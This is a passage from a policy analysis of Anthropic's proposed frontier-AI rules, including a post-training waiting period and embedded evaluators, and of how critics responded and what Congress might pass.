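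During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so they would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Suppose a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they would do what the new one could have helped them do in a little over nine, and so lose about five days. The loss grows with the size of the improvement:

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
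|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | About 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 10 times as fast | About 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore holds research back only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and a lot when it becomes a huge one. The wait also limits how often the cycle can repeat. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26.

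In its own trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the period an experiment and says it may get longer.

The rule leaves some room for interpretation. A tool that finds errors in training code may make a model safer and also make the next one cheaper to train. A lab could also split one large advance into several small ones, none of which might count as "significantly more capable" under the proposed law. Embedded evaluators could catch both problems if they had the authority to decide what counted.

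The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. In that case, 14-day waits would delay the process by at most 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days by up to 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come near the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

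The Straits Times reads the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Another, less cynical explanation is that a lab that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, whereas none would fall behind the others if every lab had to wait. This explains why the trial is shorter than the proposal, but not why two weeks is the right length.

Anthropic also took a voluntary step that may matter more, postponing pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work had not progressed enough. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core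 capability teams to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse.

### Would the new plan answer the October criticisms?

On most points, Amodei's outline asks for more than the draft did:

| Criticism of the draft | Amodei's November position | Result |
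|---|---|---|
| A danger had to be imminent and exceed the casualty or damage threshold | The government could block a model whose safeguards lagged behind its abilities | Met |
| Evaluators certified themselves | Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models | Met |
| Automated AI research was not a ground for blocking a model | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Partly met |
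| Labs could choose and pay a lenient evaluator | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Partly met |
| Commerce could not update the safety rules | A qualified agency would run the capability thresholds | Partly met |
| A judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators | A defined administrative process | Partly met |
| A judge had to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not of leaving it in use | Depends on the wording of a bill | Unmet |
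| States could not set stricter rules on the subjects covered | Federal law should be "primarily a floor" | Partly met |

"Met" means that Amodei has endorsed the idea. These positions would not bind members of Congress or the people who write Anthropic's next draft.

Giving evaluators employee-level access would make it much harder for a lab to hide a problem, but it would not make the evaluators independent. A lab that could choose its embedded evaluators might pick lenient ones, whereas a bank does not choose its government examiners.

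The process for blocking a model remains the most important gap. Amodei wants a defined procedure so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions, which is understandable after the export restrictions in June. But the FRONTIER Act and the October draft both had defined procedures, and they differed on whether a model stays in use while the company contests the decision. In his December post, Amodei again spoke favourably of making agencies justify themselves to courts, but that could happen before or after an order takes effect.

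Amodei's position on state law has moved a long way from the draft. According to Parekh, he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits, and he wants states to be free to go further in most areas. That leaves room for exceptions, which could include the power to suspend a model, a power the draft denied to state legislatures and courts.

### Too much regulation, or too little?

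David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has opposed Anthropic's proposals since September. That month, he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, without an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October he posted that the leaked draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because of its computing threshold (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He then called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

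Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier addresses much of Sacks's October complaint. The waiting period is also an odd choice for a company trying to shut out competitors, since it would slow the leaders while smaller rivals caught up. But Sacks has some evidence for his suspicion. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rules that slow every leading lab equally could keep today's leaders in front, and a newcomer with no record of working with the regulator would have the most trouble getting a licence to train.

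Liability, the remedy Sacks prefers, works poorly for the largest disasters.

Others on the right object to leaving the states free to act. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary on a different proposal, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must override state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This is too broad, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call.

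Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second, proposing shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Their essay included no government role or means of enforcement.

Safety advocates mostly thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but thought it relied too heavily on slowing down within the United States. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. In Häggström's six-generation example, waits of 60 to 90 days could use up that lead. A long American slowdown therefore needs either China's cooperation or a way to slow China too. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and tighter export controls, but the controls could make China less willing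 to talk.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't really argue for it.

Anthropic's lobbying gives advocates another reason for doubt. In October Mowshowitz inferred from the draft that the company was "roughly fine" with a compromise he found unacceptable. Anthropic published ambitious principles in June and then showed Congress a weaker text, and it could do the same with the November principles. The public could judge this more easily if Anthropic published the language it gives to congressional offices, or endorsed a bill with the powers Amodei describes.

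### What is binding, and what could Congress pass?

None of the five measures is federal law. Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could shorten or abandon its 14-day wait. State laws such as SB 53 still bind the company, but they require it to publish and report and do not limit how it uses a new model in research. In October, Cimino promised new preemption language, but no revised bill text had become public by early December.

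The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan, a Democrat, will then be in the majority instead of Obernolte, a Republican.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released a revised bill in November, adding a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Those changes bring it closer to Amodei's principles than Anthropic's own draft was. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI.

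Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But a bill needs President Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override his veto, and his administration wants federal law to override state AI laws. A floor may therefore help a bill pass the House but make it harder to enact. Earlier Senate negotiations suggest one possible compromise. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September draft that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws.

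Hashim and colleagues write that, on some forecasts, recursive self-improvement could arrive as soon as the summer of 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March and Commerce took the 180 days that the July version allows for its first rules, those rules would be ready in late August. California may move sooner, with proposals it unveiled in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. A federal floor would allow the state to enact them.
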